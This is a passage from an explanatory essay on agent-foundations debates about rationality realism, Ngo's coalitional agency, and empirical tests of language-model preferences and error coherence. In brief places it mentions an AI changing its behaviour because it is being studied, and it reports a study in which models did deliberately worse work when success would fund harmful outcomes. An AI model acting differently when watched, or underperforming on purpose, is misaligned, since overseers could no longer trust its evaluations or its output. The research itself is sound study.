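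Demski had already given two reasons for thinking Shah's standard too strict. One was that biologists have built on fitness. The theory of kin selection explains why animals help their relatives at their own expense. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings). If an animal gives up one offspring and its sibling raises three more as a result, the gene spreads, because 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 1. A biologist can use the rule without knowing what makes either animal fit.

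Shah conceded that he had been ignoring theories like this, and that a theory can take a complicated input, such as fitness, as long as people can estimate it well in practice. This supports Demski's position, since a theory of rationality might also be exact about some things while taking messy inputs from elsewhere.

Demski's other reason came from computer security. Experts there want an argument that the system is safe, based on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. They don't usually need an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If that system is a level or more above an imprecise theory, it is hard even to state the assumptions, let alone be confident in them.

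Demski has kept to this view of safety. In *Abram Demski*, his research page for the MATS training programme, he writes that a safety technique is only as good as its safety argument, and that researchers must keep track of its assumptions. He adds that observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalise, because such agents can undo patterns that would otherwise be reliable. That is a reason to be wary of Shah's comparison with antidepressants, since an AI, unlike a drug, might change its behaviour because someone is studying it.

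### Building on theories that sometimes fail

Filan thought people do build on theories much vaguer than fitness. Business schools teach rough theories of how to organise a company, and he had found a study in which management advice raised the productivity of firms in developing countries. The founders of the United States spent years discussing how a state could secure individual liberty, then built a government on their conclusions. Filan granted that neither firms nor governments are reliable enough to meet Yudkowsky's standards of security. Shah accepted both examples but said that firms and governments were one level above the theories they were built on.

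Filan agreed that each extra layer adds requirements that can break, so the chance that nothing fails shrinks exponentially. But he said engineers can design layers that tolerate errors in the ones below. For example, a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above allow for a certain amount of failure.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a system needs all five of its layers, each layer works 95% of the time, and failures are independent:

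chance that all five work = 0.95^5 ≈ 77%

Now suppose the designers make three copies of each layer and go with the majority. A layer then works if all three copies work or if exactly two do:

chance that one tripled layer works = 0.95^3 + 3 × 0.95^2 × 0.05 ≈ 99.3%

chance that all five tripled layers work ≈ 96%

The improvement depends on the copies failing independently. If the three copies of a layer rely on the same mistaken theory, they fail together, and the system is back at 77%. Voting makes the system less reliable if each copy is wrong more than half the time. The designers therefore need to know roughly how often their theory fails, and whether its failures are connected.

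David Manheim made a similar point in reply to riceissa. He argued that a precise theory has the advantage of letting people measure how much accuracy they lose as they move away from it. Economists still use the false assumption that people are perfectly rational, because they can begin to estimate how wrong it is. They can't yet do this for the more realistic models of behavioural economics.

Shah agreed that error estimates would make it easier to add layers, but he would be surprised if a mathematical theory of rationality provided estimates narrow enough to be useful. Theories of how deep learning generalizes did not provide them, except in special cases that left out deep learning's main successes. Filan was more optimistic, largely because he accepted Kosoy's argument that a simple theory of intelligence exists. Their disagreement about usefulness therefore depends on the earlier dispute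 about whether such a theory exists.

### Kosoy's comparison with cryptography

Kosoy thought that AI safety needs the most general theory. In her view, the theory a field needs depends on where its dangers come from. Aircraft designers need mechanics because wings might break and chemistry because fuel might explode, but they can ignore particle physics. Kosoy traced the danger from AI to Goodhart's curse, the tendency of anything that optimises hard for an imperfect measure of what people want to find the cases where the measure is wrong. She argued that because this tendency doesn't depend on the hardware or on the details of our world, the theory that deals with it must be equally general.

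Ngo doubted that an abstract theory would provide the specific remedy that even a general problem may need. Biologists can conclude from a general theory of evolution that species evolve faster when predators are around. Ngo thought the equivalent for intelligence would be something like "agents with more compute will perform better in novel environments", which is not very useful for safety.

Kosoy "emphatically" disagreed, citing cryptography as a messy field that theory transformed. In the 1960s one could have said that theory was nearly useless for designing codes. Claude Shannon's theory ignored the limits on an attacker's computing power. Cryptographers now prove that anyone who could break a given protocol could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. They can't prove that the problem is hard, but the safety of many protocols depends on a few connected conjectures, some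 with a lot of evidence behind them. Engineers still have to check that a real system meets the theory's assumptions. Kosoy hoped for AI algorithms with guarantees of this kind.

Cryptographers, however, can say exactly what it means to break a code, and they design the protocol themselves, whereas training produces most of what is inside a neural network. Kosoy knew that AI safety lacked an exact definition, and thought that just having one would be very helpful.

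She also described fallback plans in a reply to riceissa. The best outcome would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm that meets it, with either a proof or evidence as solid as in cryptography. Failing that, researchers could prove that an impractical algorithm is safe and argue informally that a practical one resembles it closely enough, much as deep Q-learning resembles Q-learning. The weakest plan was to rigorously model every way an AI could fail and argue informally that a particular algorithm avoids them all. She would use the best plan available when rival projects became too dangerous to ignore. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about agent foundations, because they all concern the AI that people would eventually build.

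### Building an agent or predicting one

How much a theory has to achieve also depends on how people mean to use it. Yudkowsky once wrote that creating general AI would require understanding rationality well enough to build a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Demski believed that people would eventually manage this, but he thought the important thing was to predict what an agent will do before anyone runs it. He expected only rough predictions, because nobody can be sure what a learning system will learn from a complex problem. He suspected that Ngo had mistaken claims about building agents for much stronger claims about predicting them.

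According to Rice and Manheim, building a safe agent requires people to be able to understand and predict at least one advanced AI system, while predicting agents in general requires them to do this for all such systems, including neural networks that nobody designed by hand. Rice and Manheim acknowledged that they may have gone further than Demski intended. They found nobody at MIRI who defended agent foundations by claiming it would achieve the harder goal of predicting agents in general.

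John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, was working towards that goal. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which physicists use to predict things like the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. In principle they could calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they could predict little of interest that way.

Kosoy thought this too ambitious. She cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem concerns exact answers about all programs, so it doesn't rule out rough predictions about the kinds of system that developers train. Kosoy herself said that one would need at least some constraints on how the agent is designed.

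The crux that Shah and Demski agreed on doesn't account for this distinction. A theory for building agents could be precise enough to support any number of layers and still be of little use for an AI that someone else has trained by other methods. Issa Rice's wiki suggests adding this to Shah's argument as a further premise. If this premise is true, researchers must not only produce the theory in time but also persuade developers to change how they build AI. Demski could reply that knowing how to build an agent also helps someone make rough predictions about other agents, which is plausible but hard to check before anyone has such a theory.

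### Three meanings of "realism"

Filan later decided that he, Shah and Demski had disagreed at least partly because they meant different things by "realism about rationality". Shah had assumed that if realism were false, a theory of rationality could be only about as real as the theory of liberalism, while Demski had assumed that it would be about as real as population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread. Filan leaned towards Shah's reading, but also thought realism was more like a mood than a proposition.

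This largely explains why Demski said realism was not his crux. Population genetics has exact equations, even if its models are unrealistic, and a theory of rationality like that would be well worth having. Filan had also described a bleaker possibility, in which theories of rationality could never be more precise than explanations of why England had an industrial revolution when it did. Demski didn't believe this, but he agreed that it would make a big difference if it were true.

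## Ngo's change of mind, his own theory of agency, and tests on current AI systems

In September or October 2025, seven years after his post, Ngo wrote in a comment under Altair's *Agent foundations* that he now endorsed "something very close to" rationality realism, the view he had criticised. He added that he would have to reread his own post to work out exactly how close.

He also thought researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related fields much more like physics. In 2018 he had given sociologists as an example of people whom elegant equations could mislead. A critic in the same thread had quoted that passage against Altair a few weeks earlier.

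When a reader asked for a write-up of his change of view, Ngo linked to a post that he called the closest thing he had, and to another about seeing the distinction between alignment and capabilities research as one between science and engineering. There seems to be no full account of what changed his mind, or of why he stopped thinking that intelligence is like fitness. The best guide is a theory of agency that he sketched a few months before the comment.

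### What Ngo thought existing theories leave out

Ngo published the sketch in March 2025, after leaving OpenAI to do independent research. He wanted a single mathematical framework for how agents understand and influence the world, and he thought the two best candidates each left something out.

Expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as completely separate. Ngo pointed out that real agents build both from the same concepts, so learning a new concept can change what an agent wants as well as what it believes. Agents also rely on habits learned by trial and error, often without knowing why the habits work. Such an agent is hard to describe as calculating the best action from its beliefs and goals.

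Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about where beliefs and goals come from. It models the brain as a stack of layers, each of which predicts the activity of the layer below, while the lowest predicts sensory input. When a prediction fails, the agent can either revise it or act to make it true. In this theory, a goal is a belief so rigid that changing the world is easier than changing the belief. For example, someone who firmly predicts that their hand will be around a cup can remove the mismatch by reaching for the cup.

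Ngo admired this theory, but as far as he knew it had no way to describe goals competing inside one agent. Economists can describe two expected utility maximisers bargaining. Ngo wanted to describe the bargaining within each of them too, since the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal of the same agent.

He therefore proposed "coalitional agency", in which an agent is a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent is a coalition of smaller ones. Marvin Minsky had proposed the broad idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986), and Ngo hoped to make it mathematical. He expected the right theory to be "scale-free", meaning it would apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies, countries and civilisations, because agency looks so similar at all these levels. The similarity is suggestive, but he did not measure it, and things can look alike without obeying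 the same laws.

### Sharing a cake

Ngo's main example is about what happens when two agents merge. John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, a group of expected utility maximisers that acts as a single maximiser must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and value every slice as much as the last. If Alice gets a fraction a of the cake and her utility has weight w, their merged agent maximises

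w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) × a

If w is more than 1/2, this rises with a, so Alice gets the whole cake. If w is less than 1/2, Bob gets it all. If w is exactly 1/2, a drops out and the merged agent doesn't care who gets what, so a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also be tempted to back out.

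Children solve the problem with "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake, knowing that Bob will take the bigger piece, so she does best by cutting it in half. Neither has to trust what the other says about their own preferences. Ngo calls a procedure incentive-compatible if everyone involved does best by following it. He suggested that agents who can't check each other's honesty would merge into such a procedure rather than a single maximiser.

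The example works less well if the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Suppose Alice likes both equally and knows that Bob likes only chocolate. She can make one piece out of slightly more than half the chocolate and leave the rest as the other piece. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets about three quarters of the cake. Each can still be sure of half the cake by their own standards, but Alice has a reason to exploit what she knows about Bob's tastes. Ngo acknowledged that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design.

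One commenter thought that Alice and Bob should be happy with the indifferent maximiser, which could give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. Suppose they have $12, and cakes cost $1 each for one of them and $2 each for the other, with each equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If they spend everything on the cheaper person, that person gets 12 cakes and the other gets none, so each expects an average of 6. If they split the money, one gets 6 and the other 3, so each expects an average of 4.5. Anyone who values each extra cake as much as the last should prefer the first deal. The commenter added that if each extra cake is worth less than the one before, a weighted sum can divide the cake sensibly anyway.

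Ngo agreed, but said the deal fails once the bargaining is even slightly less idealised. Both parties have a reason to lie about what their cakes cost, and whoever learns that they will get nothing has a reason to break the agreement. One of Alice's allies could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. In expected utility theory, such problems count as messy details, but Ngo takes them as hints that the theory is missing something.

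Another commenter argued that two AIs would never accept a merger if a different one was better for both, and that the mergers that pass this test are exactly those that produce an expected utility maximiser. Ngo's post contains a partial answer, which is that agents can't foresee every situation they will face, so they have to bargain over how to make decisions rather than over each outcome.

He also sketched how the subagents within one mind might do this. They would trade in a prediction market, as in logical induction, and its prices would be the agent's beliefs. They would choose the agent's goals by voting, with a randomly drawn ballot deciding the result. They would also bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. Ngo hypothesised that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to decide would often arrive at something like this arrangement.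 He has not proved it, and called the work "vague and tentative".

### Is this the realism of 2018?

Cole Wyeth, a researcher more sympathetic to AIXI, heard Ngo present these ideas at a conference and replied in a comment on another of his posts. Wyeth objected to the claim that all agents consist of subagents. A basic chess program has no subagents; it searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed rule. A weak approximation of AIXI, which keeps its beliefs separate from its rewards, has learned a range of games from scratch.

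Wyeth accepted that subagents can be useful, but expected them to end up as parts of a system with one purpose. Similarly, the Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with different jobs, but it acts so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish.

Ngo replied that if you keep dividing an agent into subagents, you end with agents so simple that they hardly need to form concepts. A subagent for picking up a cup might plan one second ahead, with utility 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. More complex agents need subagents that think in different terms, so that one can object to another's clever plan without being able to say what is wrong with it. Ngo thought that agents like AIXI would become relevant only once something could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. He put that point well beyond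 superintelligence. Wyeth has since come to doubt that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, but is still not convinced that coalitional agency should replace it.

Ngo's new position is only partly the realism he described in 2018. He now hopes for a unified mathematical theory of agency, the central idea on his 2018 list. But his agents are full of internal conflict, much like the oddly modular mind he had defended to his friend, and he still doubts that AIXI explains realistic minds. His view of perfect rationality has changed most clearly. In 2020 he suspected that the idea was incoherent, but he later told Wyeth that coalitional agents and agents like AIXI converge "in the limit of optimality". He now denies only that we can learn much from this limit about agents that fall short of it. This is close to the view of Demski, who told him in 2020 that agent foundations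 is about limited agents.

### Does the theory need experiments yet?

Most of the thread in which Ngo announced his change of mind was about testing. Altair had argued in *Agent foundations* that experiments could not yet help, because the powerful agents that the theory is about don't exist and building one to study would be too dangerous. Altair did not think existing models showed the phenomenon, and believed that researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it. Altair compared this to computer science, where people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing anything about transistors.

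The longest reply came from a self-described outsider to AI safety, whom LessWrong now lists only as "[anonymous]". The critic argued that for every elegant theory that fits the world, there are vastly more that don't, and that only experiments can tell them apart. People remember Einstein's confidence in his equations because the equations turned out to be right. The theory of computation might also be a rare case of an intuitive idea that is easy to formalise.

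The critic pointed out that researchers could already test their theories on humans and language models. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first dangerous AI, which may be just as messy. Another commenter replied that many basic concepts, including Turing machines and information theory, came from thinking. The critic answered that scientists then had to check and refine such ideas against observations.

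Altair clarified that "experiments" was not meant to cover all contact with reality. Altair worried constantly about whether assumptions were realistic. But after more than three years, Altair still had no theory that made claims strong enough to test, and would not be surprised if developing one took a few more years. The eventual aim was to make testable predictions about "current and near-future systems".

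That is a reasonable defence of not running experiments this year, but it is somewhat at odds with the claim that existing models don't show the phenomenon. If the finished theory is meant to apply to existing models, researchers could also use them to look for mistakes while building it. Outsiders also can't tell from this defence whether progress is slow or absent.

A few small groups are still looking for such theories in 2026. They include Demski and Garrabrant's team at Resolution and Altair's group, Dovetail. Kosoy published a paper on sequence prediction in April. Papers related to AIXI's theory of prediction, such as *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), also continue to appear.

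### Training on the output of random programs

In the same thread, Wyeth offered loose evidence that theory and practice are connected. If AIXI's way of weighing programs by simplicity, known as Solomonoff induction, captures something general about prediction, a model trained on the output of random programs should do better than chance on data it was not trained on.

Bloem (2025) tested this in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*. Bloem fed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, then fed some of the output through further random networks, which gave it more structure. Bloem trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on about 20 million of these sequences, then tested it on English text, German text and computer code without further training.

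The transformer predicted the real text and code much better than chance, and larger versions did better. It also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five preceding characters, using counts from the same passage. When Bloem then trained it on Wikipedia or on code, it reached roughly the same final performance as a network trained from scratch but needed about a million fewer examples. That figure excludes the 20 million synthetic examples it had already trained on, so the earlier training is worthwhile only if many later tasks make use of it.

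This supports Kosoy, who expected the theory of prediction to be the foundation of a science of intelligence. Data from very different sources do seem to share some patterns. But the transformer lost to the simple statistical model on most of the artificial test sets. One set it failed to solve consisted of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, although a very short program can predict this data as well as possible. Bloem concedes that calling the method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

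Random neural networks also seem to have produced better training data than a simulated general-purpose computer, which is closer to Solomonoff's definition. Bloem suggests that the networks may run faster on modern chips, or that their built-in biases may suit natural language better. If the biases matter, some of the success comes from details the general theory leaves out. The trained transformer is also as hard to understand as any other, and Ngo's original complaint was about understanding.

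### Do language models have utility functions?

Someone whose preferences run in a circle, like the fruit-swapper in the money pump, has no utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility to each event, allowing for some random variation:

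chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an event's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If two events have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and in the largest ones preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of events. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results count against the idea that language models' preferences are just noise. They are weaker evidence for a compact theory, because the fitted function is a table of a thousand numbers,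 with an average and a measure of variation for each event. It doesn't explain where those numbers come from.

Other researchers have found that one utility function is not always enough to predict a language model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of cities, isotopes, jokes or people in moral dilemmas. In a dilemma about a runaway car, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

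They found more inconsistencies than a single ranking would produce with the same kind of random noise on every option. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between options, which could explain some of the inconsistencies, but not a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

A mixture of several consistent rankings, with one picked at random for each answer, often predicted the choices better. This looks a little like Ngo's coalition deciding by random ballot, but Chawla and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models, and the mixture involves no bargaining. The rankings need not represent rival values either, since one model's answers required the equivalent of nearly five rankings even for city populations, which have only one correct order. Another model's answers fit a single ranking on the moral dilemmas but required about three for jokes.

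A model could also have consistent preferences without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, which predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. The prompts came in pairs, with one offering an outcome the model had ranked highly and the other an outcome it had ranked low.

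Judges who couldn't see the offers preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when they were simply urged to make an effort. They also didn't ignore the offers, because they did worse work when success would fund something generally harmful. An expected utility maximiser would work harder if that improved its chances of getting an outcome it preferred. The utilities fitted to these models describe their answers to a certain kind of question but don't seem to drive their behaviour in general.

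### Do larger models make more coherent mistakes?

If AI systems become more like expected utility maximisers as they improve, their remaining mistakes might be expected to look more like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

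error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, though they did not test every model on every task.

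The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, and this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the size of these transformers increased, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

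Incoherence can rise even as total error falls. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, total error drops from 10 to 4 but incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. The main tasks had known correct answers, so the results provide little evidence about what a model would do if its training had rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate in that case as models improve.

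Better models did not consistently make more coherent errors, which gives some support to Ngo's doubts about describing realistic agents by their ideal limit. The results don't count against a compact theory of limited agents, which could include a law for how errors build up over a long task. The tested models date from 2025, and models from late 2026 can work reliably for much longer, so the pattern may have changed.
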